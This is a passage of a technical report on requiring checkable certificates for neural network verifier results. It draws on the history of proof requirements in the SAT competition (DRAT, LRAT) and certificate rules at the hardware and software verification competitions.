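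The checker has to supply the missing reasoning. It confirms that the tree is complete, builds the constraints for each leaf from the network file, and uses Gurobi to test whether they have a solution. It accepts the proof if Gurobi finds no solution at any leaf. Duong and colleagues prove that this method is correct if the solver is correct, and suggest using several solvers to guard against solver errors.

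Checking a proof tree can require solving part of the original problem again. If a leaf fixes the state of every neuron, the checker only has to solve a linear program, a set of linear constraints that standard methods handle reliably without splitting cases. But in most leaves, many neurons are undecided. In the tests, the average was 601 for leaves from NeuralSAT and 414 for leaves from α,β-CROWN. Duong and colleagues represent each undecided neuron with a variable that must be either 0 or 1, and a solver may have to split cases on those variables itself. A tree with a single leaf and no splits would also count as a proof under the format's definition. It would contain nothing the checker could use, so Gurobi would have to solve the whole problem.

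APTP is therefore best understood as guided re-solving, though it does catch some serious errors. The checker would reject the incomplete tree of a verifier that skipped a case, like the two that Zhou and colleagues altered. It would also reject a proof in which the verifier closed a case by miscalculating a bound, unless the checker made the same mistake.

That condition is not always met. Six of the thirteen verifiers at VNN-COMP 2026 can use Gurobi, according to descriptions collected by Ladner and colleagues, and for α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck it is more than an option. An error in Gurobi, or a common mistake in how programs pass problems to it, could affect both the verifier and the checker. The constraints for undecided neurons also contain lower and upper limits on each neuron's input. If the checker computes those limits wrongly, it can exclude a real counterexample,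 as the faulty chords did in the small example. The trusted base therefore includes both Gurobi and the code that computes the limits.

A stronger version of the format would keep the tree and add evidence at the leaves. When a leaf's linear constraints are contradictory, Farkas' lemma guarantees that multipliers exist that prove the contradiction. The solver could record these once, and later readers would then need only a simple checker. If the solver had to split a leaf again, the tree would need to include those splits too.

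### What the fastest verifiers would have to record

Gokavarapu proposes a general form for such evidence, in which every number is an exact fraction. One type of certificate proves that constraints are contradictory, using Farkas' lemma as stated above. Another proves that a new inequality cᵀv ≤ τ follows from Av ≤ b, by giving multipliers with

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = cᵀ and λᵀb ≤ τ.

The only difference is that the sum must produce the new inequality instead of a contradiction. A verifier could use this type of certificate to justify each tightened bound and then build on that bound. Gokavarapu also proves that proving a contradiction among constraints on d variables never takes more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many constraints there are.

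Bound-propagation verifiers already compute numbers that could serve as certificates. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes three steps in α-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN. The method first computes a range for the input of every neuron in a layer. It then replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies below it. Finally, it substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a lower bound that depends only on the network's input.

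The α in the name is the slope of the line. For any α between 0 and 1, the line αs never rises above ReLU(s), so every choice gives a valid bound, though not always a useful one. Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative in the small network above. If both neurons use the same slope α, then h₁ ≥ αx and h₂ ≥ −αx, which add up to y ≥ 0. If the slopes are 1 and 0, the sum gives only y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. The verifier's work is finding good slopes, while the checker only needs to confirm that each slope lies between 0 and 1 and repeat the substitution.

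George and colleagues define a certificate format of this kind in TorchLean. The file contains the range of each neuron's input, linear bounds for each step of the network, the slopes α, and, optionally, which neurons a split has fixed on or off. A checker written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, repeats each step and compares the results. So far the demonstrations are modest. In one, the checker confirmed exported bounds for a handwritten-digit classifier with no hidden neurons. In another, bound propagation inside Lean proved six of 30 problems on a small MNIST network, while a version of α-CROWN running outside Lean proved 13. The outside results become TorchLean claims only after Lean has replayed them.

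Full α,β-CROWN would have to record more than this. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible combinations of values, and each would need its own justification. On smaller networks it passes problems to a mixed integer solver, and the file would have to include that solver's case splits. It also handles many functions besides ReLU. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the method works for any function the program can enclose between linear bounds, so the checker would need a proved rule for each one. The verifier computes in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point on graphics processors, so its recorded bounds may differ slightly from the exact ones. A checker that required an exact match would reject correct work, so the checker should instead compute its own safe bounds from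 the recorded slopes.

A single format may not suit every verifier. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) sorts verifiers by the kind of mathematical evidence they construct. Some find multipliers for a simplified problem in a single pass. Others divide the inputs into regions and bound the output on each, or prove that no combination of on-off states is possible. Others, such as CORA and PyRAT, push a geometric description of all the inputs forward through the network. Several combine these methods. All of them could in principle record their steps, but a common format would need a rule for each type of step.

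Some unsat verdicts could not come with a certificate. SobolBox bases its verdicts on samples, and NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A certificate requirement would exclude both, because neither method proves that no counterexample exists.

### Proving the verifier correct instead

If a machine-checked proof can cover a checker, it could also cover a verifier, making certificates for individual verdicts unnecessary. Tobler and colleagues took this approach after finding the faulty Lipschitz program described earlier. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language that checks a program against a formal description of what it should do. Their program computes Lipschitz limits once for each network and then uses them to test each answer the network gives, and the Dafny proof covers both stages.

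This method works well because it is simple. It involves no search, applies to plain fully connected ReLU networks, and uses a training method that makes networks robust everywhere. A user gets a trustworthy answer for every new input without storing or checking any file. But if a network wasn't trained this way, the Lipschitz bound may be too loose to show that it is robust around a given image, even when it is.

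Another approach is to prove the mathematics behind a verifier without checking its code. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which does this automatically. A developer describes a method for computing bounds in a special language, and ProveSound tries to prove that the bounds are valid for networks of any structure. This could catch a wrong formula before anyone builds a verifier on it. It would not catch a mistake made in translating a correct formula into fast code for graphics processors, which is the kind of mistake the faulty Lipschitz program contained.

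TorchLean combines the approaches. It contains a basic form of bound propagation with proved rules, and treats faster outside programs as sources of certificates for Lean to check. The proved core can therefore stay small, and developers can change the outside programs freely.

For the leading verifiers, this division of labour seems more practical than proving the whole verifier correct, which Desmartin and colleagues thought close to infeasible. Better automated proving may change that, but every new release would still need a new proof, while a certificate can be checked however the verifier was built. Vibecheck's developers, for example, produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If each unsat verdict came with a certificate, nobody would need to review Vibecheck's code to trust those verdicts.

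### How strong a certificate should be

"Certificate" could mean anything from an APTP file to a proof that Imandra has checked. The table orders the possible checks by how much a reader must still trust after each one, starting with rerunning the verifier, which needs no certificate.

| Check | What the reader runs | Errors it can expose | What the reader still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The same verifier again | Misreported results, random failures | The whole verifier |
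| Independent re-solving | Another solver, on the whole problem or on each leaf | Errors that the two programs do not share | The other solver and any shared libraries |
| Replay | A checker that repeats the recorded steps in rounded arithmetic | Missing cases, wrong bounds, invalid lemmas | The checker's code and its rounding |
| Exact replay | The same kind of checker with exact numbers | Also steps that hold only because of rounding | The checker's code |
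| Verified checker | An exact checker with a machine-checked soundness proof | Also errors in the checker's own logic | The theorem prover and the code that reads the files |

The order is only approximate. Re-solving a problem with an unrelated program that uses exact arithmetic may deserve more confidence than a careless replay. Using a theorem prover does not guarantee the highest level. In the MNIST comparison, for example, TorchLean repeated the bound calculations in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's proofs do not cover. A checker can also protect against rounding errors without exact fractions by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that errors only make the bounds looser. George and colleagues have proved that TorchLean's interval arithmetic for 32-bit numbers, which rounds this way, encloses the true result.

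Replay with safe rounding is a reasonable minimum for a rule to require. The checker does no search, so its work depends on the length of the certificate rather than on the difficulty of the original problem. It can also be short enough for outsiders to read, or for a team to prove correct later without changing the format. Independent re-solving is still useful, especially while few verifiers can do better, but a rule that accepts it should name the solver as part of the trusted base.

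Marabou comes closest to meeting this standard, apart from its preprocessing. Duong and colleagues' version of α,β-CROWN records the splits, and TorchLean's format can store the bounds and slopes. A complete certificate for α,β-CROWN would have to combine the two and justify each cutting plane.

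## How the SAT competition came to require proofs

The third premise, that requirements have worked elsewhere, rests mainly on the example of SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or", such as (a ∨ ¬b). A solution assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause is true, and it is the evidence for a sat verdict.

In 2011 the SAT competition guarded against wrong unsat verdicts much as VNN-COMP does today. *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, 2011) required no proofs in the main track and disqualified any solver that returned unsat on a formula already known to be satisfiable. Disqualification is harsher than VNN-COMP's 150-point penalty, but it has the same weakness, because somebody must first find the solution that the solver missed.

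SAT solvers of that period had many bugs. Fleury (2024) recounts in *SAT solvers* that in 2010 Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere tested solvers on randomly generated formulas, a technique called fuzzing, and found errors in nearly all of them. Comparing two solvers' answers is only a partial remedy. Fleury, who develops solvers, points out that many share a very similar central loop, so it is hard to say what would make two of them independent. A compiler bug can also make a correct program give wrong answers, and one led to a wrong answer at the 2013 competition.

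### A proof in two clauses

Consider a formula with four clauses:

1. (a ∨ b)
2. (a ∨ ¬b)
3. (¬a ∨ b)
4. (¬a ∨ ¬b)

Each clause rules out one of the four combinations of values for a and b, so the formula is unsatisfiable. A proof of this needs only two lines, the clause (a) followed by the empty clause, which contains nothing that could be true.

The checker tests the first line by assuming the opposite, ¬a. Clause 1 then forces b to be true and clause 2 forces it to be false, which is a contradiction. So (a) must hold, and the checker adds it to the list as clause 5. The empty clause has no opposite to assume, so the checker starts from the clauses alone. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 then makes b true, and that makes clause 4 false. The checker has reached a contradiction without assuming anything, so no solution exists.

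Following forced values like this is called unit propagation. A clause that passes the test has the reverse unit propagation (RUP) property. Iser and Schreiber (2025) explain in their lecture slides, *Practical SAT Solving*, that adding such a clause is safe because no solution of the existing clauses can make the new one false.

Most solvers try values for some variables and work out what follows. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it learns a new clause that rules out the combination of values that led to it. Every clause learned this way has the RUP property, so the solver can write a proof just by printing each clause as it learns it.

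The competition eventually adopted DRAT (Delete Resolution Asymmetric Tautologies), a format that adds two things to RUP. One is a record of which clauses the solver deletes. Solvers learn thousands of clauses per second and soon discard most of them to save memory, and a checker that kept them all would slow down. In the example, clauses 1 and 2 are no longer needed once the checker has accepted (a). Deletions need no justification, since removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

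The other addition, the RAT rule, allows clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot remove its last solution. Suppose b occurs only without negation, as in the formula (b ∨ c). The clause (b) does not follow, because c could be true and b false. But any solution remains a solution if we switch b to true, so a formula that has a solution still has one after we add (b).

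In general, the solver names one part ℓ of the new clause C, where ℓ is a variable or its negation. For every clause D that contains ¬ℓ, the checker removes ¬ℓ from D and joins the rest to C. The checker accepts C if every resulting clause has the RUP property. In the example, no clause contains ¬b, so there is nothing to test. Solvers need this rule because some of their simplifications change a formula's solutions without changing whether it has any.

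### From optional tracks to the main track

The competition tried out proofs before the fuzzing study. Van Gelder (2012), in *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations*, reports that only one solver had any success in the first proof track, in 2005, and that its proofs were extremely long because it used an inefficient procedure. A revision shortened them by several orders of magnitude. More solvers took part in 2007, with better results. Biere (2022), in *Trusting SAT Solvers / Proofs*, lists further proof tracks in 2009 and 2011. The tracks remained optional, and the 2011 track had no prizes or official ranking.

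In 2013 the organisers made proofs compulsory in some tracks. The SAT Competition's *Description of the Tracks* (2013) lists three certified tracks for unsatisfiable formulas, one each for practical applications, hard combinatorial problems and random formulas. Under the rules of SAT Competition (2013), a formula counted as solved in these tracks only if the organisers' checker verified the proof. A rejected proof received no credit but did not disqualify the solver. Other tracks mixed satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas and did not require proofs.

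Sources disagree about when the proof requirement reached the main track. Biere gives 2013. The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) page says that "this year" all main-track participants must supply certificates, which suggests 2020, but the 2021 and 2022 pages contain the same sentence.

The rules for each year suggest that the main track began requiring proofs in 2016. Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo (2017) explain in *SAT Competition 2016* that the organisers had dropped the separate tracks for unsatisfiable formulas and now counted an unsatisfiable formula in the main track as solved only if the solver produced a valid DRAT proof. The SAT Competition's *Description of Tracks* (2018) and the rules of SAT Race (2019), a smaller event held in place of that year's competition, contain the same requirement, so the "this year" sentence is probably left over from an older page. Biere's date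 is right for the certified tracks but not for the main track.

| Years | Where proofs of unsat verdicts were compulsory | Accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2011 | Nowhere, but special tracks invited them | Resolution, later also RUP |
| 2013 | Three tracks for unsatisfiable formulas | Resolution or RUP-based |
| 2014 | Tracks for unsatisfiable formulas | DRAT |
| 2016 to 2022 | Main track | DRAT |
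| 2023 to 2026 | Main track | DRAT or a more general format, with a choice of checkers |

The proof requirement removed the reward for guessing, which still exists in VNN-COMP. In the SAT competition's main track, an unsat verdict without a proof receives no credit, no matter how hard it would be to find a solution that disproves it.

### Why DRAT beat resolution

Early proof formats used resolution, in which each step lists the earlier clauses it combines. In the four-clause example, clauses 1 and 2 combine to give (a), clauses 3 and 4 give (¬a), and these two give the empty clause. A checker only has to confirm each combination, but the solver must record which clauses produced each new one.

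The 2013 organisers accepted both resolution proofs and RUP proofs. According to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013) page, resolution proofs are fast to check but can be huge and are hard to get a solver to produce. RUP proofs are typically small, and adding them to a solver usually takes about ten lines of code, but checking them can be slow. The organisers also supplied a patch that made MiniSat, a solver on which many others are built, write RUP-based proofs.

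Solver developers clearly preferred proof formats that took less work to support. Every participant in 2013 chose a RUP-based format (SAT Competition, *Certified UNSAT*, 2014), and the organisers then settled on DRAT alone. In *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*, Heule (2016) lists ease of writing as the first design goal, so that many solvers would support the format. Some solvers also used techniques that resolution cannot express, and DRAT has an extra rule that can often handle them.

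It helped that the solvers shared so much code. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo (2020), in *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken*, count 30 MiniSat-based solvers among the 36 that entered the 2018 competition. A few lines added to one solver could therefore be copied into most of the others.

Neural network verifiers differ more in method than SAT solvers do, but one of the 2013 formats, BDRUP, is encouraging. It was designed for solvers that split a problem into cases, as branch and bound does. Its proofs record each split and each closed case, and a simple conversion turns every closed case into a clause that rules it out. Solvers with different search methods could therefore use the same checker.

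### Hints and verified checkers

DRAT leaves the checker to search for the forced values at every step. Doing this quickly takes complicated code, which can have bugs of its own. Checkers with machine-checked proofs of correctness existed but were too slow for practical use.

Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, solved this problem by splitting the work between two programs. A fast, unverified checker processes the DRAT proof and writes a new one with hints, in a format called LRAT. The hints list the clauses to use at each step, in order. For the example above, the new proof contains:

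- clause 5, (a), with the hints 1 and 2
- clause 6, the empty clause, with the hints 5, 3 and 4

A second checker follows the hints without searching. To test clause 5, it assumes ¬a, derives b from clause 1, and finds that clause 2 is now false. This checker is simple enough to program inside a theorem prover and prove correct. The fast checker no longer has to be trusted, because a wrong hint makes the second checker reject the proof.

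The researchers built two verified checkers and tested them on 225 proofs, totaling 250 GB, that the unverified checker DRAT-trim had processed. One checker, written in the theorem prover ACL2, confirmed 212 proofs in a total of just under 17 hours. The other, written in Coq, confirmed 161 within a limit of 24 hours per proof. The ACL2 checker rejected 11 proofs. The Coq checker also rejected seven of these and ran out of time on the other four. The researchers confirmed by hand that the smallest ones were invalid. DRAT-trim must have either accepted faulty proofs or converted sound ones incorrectly.

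DRAT, the easier format for solvers to write, was adopted first. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that writing LRAT directly would slow solvers down and require complicated code. It became practical years later, when Fleury and other developers added it to the solver CaDiCaL. They found some overhead, mostly from writing very large files to disk, but solving and checking together became much faster than with DRAT.

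### Large files and faulty deletions

In 2014 a few runs produced proofs that exceeded the 100 GB storage limit. The organisers responded by accepting a binary version of DRAT that takes about a third of the space. Proofs of mathematical results can be much larger. Biere puts the proof of a result about Pythagorean triples at 200 terabytes. For another problem, Schur Number Five, Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo cite figures of just over 14 years of processor time to solve it and 20.5 years to check the proof.

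A less visible defect affected most of the proofs. Suppose a solver has established that x is true. It may delete the clauses (x) and (x ∨ y) from memory, because both are satisfied, but it keeps the value of x. Many solvers recorded both deletions in their proofs. A checker that applied them would lose the value of x and could be unable to verify a later step that depends on it.

The usual checkers avoided this problem by ignoring deletions of clauses that fix a variable's value, although the definition of DRAT requires a checker to carry out every deletion. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo wrote a checker that follows the definition and ran it on 3,605 proofs from solvers in the 2018 competition. It rejected 2,762, or 77%. To show that the checker was not at fault, they had it write a small certificate for each rejection, and a separate tool confirmed all of the certificates.

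The verdicts were still reliable, because earlier work had shown that a formula is unsatisfiable whenever a checker that ignores these deletions accepts a proof of it. But the checkers in use did not follow the published definition, so a new checker written from that definition would reject most of the competition's proofs. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo traced the problem to the patch that first gave MiniSat proof output. The mistake spread through the same shared code that had made proof output easy to adopt. The two researchers supplied small fixes, and their checker was about as fast as the existing ones.

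A DRAT checker can also reject correct reasoning. Fleury's solver IsaSAT has a machine-checked proof that its answers are right, but it still had to write DRAT proofs to enter the main track. One of its simplifications looks for variables that the original formula never negates, like b in the earlier example. DRAT does not distinguish original clauses from learned ones, and a learned clause may contain ¬b, so the checker must test an extra case, which may fail. In the competition, the checker rejected some of IsaSAT's proofs for this reason, even though the solver's answers were correct.

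### Techniques that were hard to log

A proof requirement can keep a useful method, such as symmetry breaking, out of the main contest. If swapping two variables leaves a formula unchanged, a solver can often ignore half of the possibilities by adding clauses that allow only one ordering of their values. These clauses do not follow from the formula, but if the formula has a solution, they leave at least one.

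In 2016 the solver BreakIDCOMiniSatPS used symmetry breaking and did not write proofs, so it entered only the No-Limits track, which did not require them. It won the track, solving 178 formulas to the runner-up's 162. Balyo and colleagues note that DRAT can express symmetry breaking in principle, but Felgenhauer (2017), in *Beyond DRAT*, argued that its support was inadequate and proposed a separate form of certificate. He thought extending the format had become less risky because a machine-checked proof could now show that the more complicated checker was correct.

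The organisers later accepted other kinds of proof. In 2023, teams could choose between proof checkers for the first time, according to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page for that year. By 2024 they could choose VeriPB, which works with inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1 and can justify symmetry breaking more directly. In 2026, ten years after symmetry breaking had competed outside the proof requirement, a solver that uses it won the main track under that requirement. It combines the solver Kissat with satsuma, a symmetry-breaking program, and solved 276 formulas, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026).

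### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 SAT Competition requires main-track solvers to supply certificates for both sat and unsat verdicts, according to its *Competition Tracks* page. Each solver has 5,000 seconds and 32 GB of memory per formula. Teams choose one of three checkers, listed on the competition's *Output Format* page as DPR, GRAT and VeriPB, and the organisers provide a formally verified checking process for each.

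Checking has its own time limit, which in 2025 was 45,000 seconds, nine times the limit for solving (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). If the checker runs out of time, the formula counts as unsolved. A solver's score is the sum of its running times, with each unsolved formula counted as twice the solving limit, so a missing proof adds 10,000 seconds.

Wrong answers have heavier consequences. In 2025 the organisers disqualified solvers for giving a false solution or for returning unsat on a formula known to be satisfiable. *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) also listed an incorrect proof as a reason for disqualification. The 2025 list omits incorrect proofs, which brings it closer to the original policy of 2013. IsaSAT's case supports treating incorrect proofs more leniently.

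Two exemptions remain. Solvers whose techniques cannot yet produce certificates may enter an Experimental track, but to win an award there they must outperform "any of the top three solvers" of the main track. The parallel track, where solvers use many processor cores at once, requires evidence only for sat verdicts.

Proofs are harder for parallel solvers because their cores exchange clauses while they work. The usual formats require one file with all the steps in a valid order, which a single core then checks. KIT entered a version of its parallel solver Mallob that checked proofs while it ran. It performed significantly worse than KIT's main entry, but it also used a different underlying solver, so checking may explain only part of the gap. *A Natively Parallel Proof* (Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, 2026) describes a method that instead spreads both the proof files and the checking over many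 cores. It reports little overhead during solving in tests on up to 3,072 cores. If others can reproduce this, the main technical reason for exempting parallel solvers from the proof requirement may soon disappear.

### What the requirement changed

In 2005 only one solver had any success with proofs. When Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote about LRAT, shortly after the main track began to require proofs, all leading solvers could write DRAT or similar formats. The requirement gave developers a strong reason to add proof output, but the format had also become much easier to produce. We can't tell from this history how many would have added it without the requirement.

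Evidence about reliability is weaker because nobody appears to have repeated the 2010 fuzzing study on comparable solvers after 2016, so there is no measured fall in the number of bugs. Fleury compares SAT solvers with solvers for MaxSAT, the related problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Without proofs, developers test MaxSAT solvers by comparing their answers on random inputs, and Fleury writes that all of these solvers are still buggy, as SAT solvers once were. This supports the case for proofs, but it is an expert's judgement about a different kind of program.

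Biere writes that certification keeps competitors from taking unsound "short-cuts", and that developers use proofs to find bugs during testing. He is a leading solver author and has helped run these events, so he is an expert but not a neutral observer. Part of his claim holds without statistics, because a main-track solver cannot gain from a false unsat verdict unless the checker also fails. This doesn't show whether solvers make fewer mistakes when nobody checks their proofs. If they do, fuzzing and shared code may also have contributed.

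Wrong answers can go unnoticed when nobody checks them. Fleury and colleagues examined the first version of another group's experiment comparing old and new solvers, and found formulas that some solvers had declared satisfiable and others unsatisfiable. The group had not compared the answers. It later removed solvers with too many incorrect results, but according to Fleury it kept some that were known to give wrong answers.

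Many solvers still entered the competition after it began requiring proofs. There were 36 in 2018 and, according to SAT Competition slides, 49 sequential solvers, the kind that enter the main track, in 2023. By 2025 the number of sequential solvers had fallen to 26. The requirement probably did not cause this drop, since it was already in force in 2023, and the number of parallel solvers, which need no proofs of unsat verdicts, fell by the same proportion, from 15 to 8. Without comparable figures from before 2013, it is impossible to tell whether the requirement kept some teams away from the start.

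Solvers also kept getting faster. Fleury, Biere and others collected the winners since 2002 and ran them on formulas from 2002, 2011, 2021 and 2022. Newer solvers solved more formulas in all four sets, and progress was steady. Compulsory proofs are therefore unlikely to have seriously held back the field, though progress might have been faster without them. According to Codel and colleagues, checking a proof still takes about as long as solving the formula, except with LRAT, where checking is much faster. In 2025 some runs also crashed on machines with less memory than before, partly because of large proofs. The organisers' computers did much of the extra work, and checking time did not count towards the score. Codel and colleagues have asked whether a future track should rank solvers by solving and checking time combined.

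## Certificate rules in other solver competitions

SAT solvers all read the same simple kind of formula and many share code, so proofs may have spread among them for reasons that do not apply to neural network verifiers. Organisers of other solver competitions have also asked for certificates, with mixed results. The best-documented success is the Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC), which made certificates mandatory in one track in 2024.

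### How to certify a circuit

A hardware model checker decides whether a digital circuit can ever reach a state that violates a given property. The circuit stores its state in one-bit latches, and at every step logic gates compute the next state from the current state and the inputs. If a violation is possible, the certificate is a trace, a list of inputs that leads the circuit from a starting state to the violation. A simulator can replay the trace, just as anyone can run a neural network on a counterexample. If no violation is possible, the certificate has to cover runs of any length.

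Suppose a three-bit counter starts at 0, adds 2 at each step and returns to 0 after 6, and the property to prove is that it never shows 5. A proof by induction must show that the property holds at the start and that no step can break it. The second part fails, because 3 satisfies the property but the next step leads to 5. The counter never reaches 3, but the property alone does not exclude it. Induction works with a stronger property, that the number is always even, because 0 is even, adding 2 keeps the number even, and 5 is odd.

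HWMCC's certificate expresses such an argument as a witness circuit, a second circuit with its own property. For the counter, the witness needs only one latch, for the last binary digit, which starts at 0 and never changes. Its property is that this digit is 0. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, define five checks that a witness must pass:

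1. Every starting state of the original circuit matches a starting state of the witness.
2. Every step of the original circuit matches a step of the witness.
3. Whenever the witness's property holds, the original property holds too.
4. The witness's property holds in all of the witness's starting states.
5. If the witness's property holds in one state, it also holds after the next step.

If the original circuit could reach a violation, the first three checks imply that the witness could match it step by step and would violate its own property. The last two checks rule this out by induction.

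Each check involves at most one step of either circuit, although the conclusion covers runs of any length. The organisers' checker, Certifaiger, turns each check into a SAT problem, which the solver Kissat then solves. A quick extra test confirms that the witness's starting values have no circular dependencies. Checking therefore involves some search, and its result depends on Kissat being correct. This is weaker than replaying recorded steps, but the gap is easier to close than with most solvers because Kissat can write proofs of its unsat verdicts. Froleyks and colleagues name a fully verified checker as a future goal.

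### The first compulsory year

The 2024 track had 319 problems. Each program had one hour per problem on a 16-core machine, and the organisers allowed ten hours to check each certificate. An answer with an invalid certificate counted as unsolved.

The winner, ric3, solved 248 problems. Checking all of its certificates added 34% to the time it had spent on those problems, compared with 2% to 66% for the other programs. Nearly all of ric3's extra time went on witness circuits, and only 2% on replaying traces. Across all programs, witness circuits were on average (geometric mean) 1.74 times as large as the circuits they certified, and more than 80% were less than twice as large.

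Witness size predicted checking time poorly. The largest witness had over seven million gates, for a circuit with fewer than 2,000, but Certifaiger checked it in less time than the model checker took to solve the problem. Two of the slowest witnesses to check were 20% smaller than the original circuit.

On six problems, solving and checking together exceeded the one-hour solving limit by more than 5%. For five of these, another program produced a certificate that took less than 100 seconds to check, so the difficulty came from the certificate rather than the problem. Only ric3 solved the sixth. No check reached the ten-hour limit.

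Certifaiger and the trace simulator rejected 44 of the 1,536 certificates: 23 traces and 21 witness circuits. One program, supercar, produced 20 of the faulty traces. For eight of those 20, other programs had proved that no violation exists, so supercar's verdicts were false alarms. Comparing the programs' answers would have exposed those eight errors even without certificates. The 21 rejected witness circuits are harder to interpret, because a faulty certificate can accompany a correct verdict.

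Tests before the competition are better evidence that certificates help find bugs. The organisers ran the programs on randomly generated circuits, and at first every program produced invalid certificates. They reduced the failing circuits to small examples and sent them to the developers. Most programs then passed thousands of tests. Some of the bugs may have been in the code that writes certificates, but developers would have had much less to test if their programs had printed only a verdict.

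Froleyks and colleagues also compared ric3 with ABC, a widely used model checker that had dominated the track since 2008. ABC cannot write witness circuits, so it could not compete in 2024. They ran both programs on the older computers that the organisers had used in 2020:

| Problems | Solved by ric3 | Solved and checked by ric3 within the hour | Solved by ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 324 from 2020 | 297 | 296 | 261 |
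| 319 from 2024 | 243 | 242 | 227 |

On the 2024 problems, ABC caught up with ric3 only during the first 30 seconds, when checking time matters most. But this was the 2020 version of ABC, so ric3 had the benefit of four more years of progress. The comparison shows that a program can write certificates and still lead the field, but it does not measure how much writing them slowed ric3. More directly, Froleyks and colleagues found that writing certificates did not measurably slow model checking. Several of them organise the competition and designed the certificate format, so they had an interest in its success, although the competition's results and problems are public.

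### Did the rule attract competitors?

Froleyks and colleagues report that participation rose from three programs in 2020 to a record nine in 2024. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, count eight competing programs for 2024. Both figures are right, because the nine programs on the HWMCC (2024) results page include voiraig, the organisers' own reference program. Three of the other eight are versions of NCIP, so there were fewer than eight teams.

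The rise is weak evidence that certificates attract competitors, because much else had changed. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2024* (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, 2024) reports that the 2020 event had only word-level tracks, which describe circuits using whole numbers instead of single bits. The bit-level track returned in 2024 after several years, and 250 of its 319 problems were new. ABC's absence also gave other teams a better chance of winning. Participants told the organisers that the certificate rule had levelled the playing field, but they may have meant only that it kept ABC out.

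A comparison within 2024 also suggests that the rule was not the main cause. The word-level track without arrays did not require certificates for safe circuits, and it drew seven competing programs, almost as many as the bit-level track. Interest had apparently grown in both tracks. A more cautious conclusion is that the requirement did not deter teams. Participants found that writing a correct model checker took far more work than adding certificates to it.

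### The second year

The HWMCC (2025) rules again required both traces and witness circuits in the bit-level safety track, and they made traces compulsory in the word-level tracks. A track for liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, also returned. Traces were compulsory in that track, but certificates that a property holds were optional, because nobody has yet worked out how to certify all the methods that programs use for these properties.

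Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, report results on 330 bit-level safety problems. They also ran the 2020 version of ABC for comparison:

| Program | Solved | Solved with a valid certificate | Reasons for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ric3 | 274 | 274 | |
| ric3-multi | 271 | 266 | 4 invalid witnesses, 1 checking timeout |
| supercar | 255 | 255 | |
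| aic3 | 250 | 248 | 2 invalid witnesses |
| avy | 245 | 226 | 15 invalid traces, 3 invalid witnesses, 1 checking timeout |
| ncip | 135 | 135 | |
| ABC (not competing) | 255 | 80 | 167 missing witnesses, 8 invalid traces |

Supercar, which had produced 20 invalid traces a year earlier, produced none and came third. ABC solved just as many problems but would have got credit for fewer than a third of them. Its 167 uncertified verdicts may all be correct. The drawback of a strict rule is that a strong program gets no credit for correct verdicts until somebody adds certificates to it, and ABC's developers had not done so by 2025.

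In the two bit-level tracks, checking took 33 hours and solving took 900, a ratio of under 4%. This isn't directly comparable to the 34% reported for ric3, which covers only solved problems, because the 900 hours include failed attempts, many of which ran for the full hour. If we include ric3's failed attempts in 2024, its checking time also falls to about 5% of its solving time. Organisers planning a budget need the ratio that includes failed attempts, but the ratio for solved problems is more relevant to a user waiting for one certified answer.

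### Software and its competing validators

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) has a harder task because it evaluates programs that verify ordinary C and Java code. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 2026 event ran 61 verifiers on up to 36,402 C problems. A verifier that reports a violation should supply a violation witness, which describes how to reach it, and one that reports a correct program should supply a correctness witness, which typically lists facts that always hold at certain points in the code.

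SV-COMP has 16 validators for C rather than one official checker. Different teams write the validators and enter them in a separate contest. A verifier receives credit if at least one validator confirms its witness. Several programs, including CPAchecker and UAutomizer, compete as both verifiers and validators, so the only validator that confirms a witness may share code with the verifier that produced it. In 2026, the validators processed 229,118 witnesses from the C verifiers.

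The validators can also be wrong, and the organisers often have no independent way to tell. If a verifier's verdict contradicts the known answer, they know its witness is bad. For most other witnesses, they rely on a vote among the validators. The majority decision stands if at least two validators reach a result and at least 75% of those agree. Otherwise, the witness does not affect the validators' scores. A vote may be the best available method, but validators that share a mistake can outvote one that is right.

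SV-COMP does not require correctness witnesses in every category. In 2026 it supported no witness format for C problems about arrays, floating-point numbers, dynamic memory or data races. Formats for termination and some problems with parallel programs were still being tested. In all these categories, a verdict of "correct" earned points if it matched the known answer. Elsewhere, a correct proof earned 2 points if its witness was confirmed and nothing otherwise, and a tool lost 32 points for a false proof.

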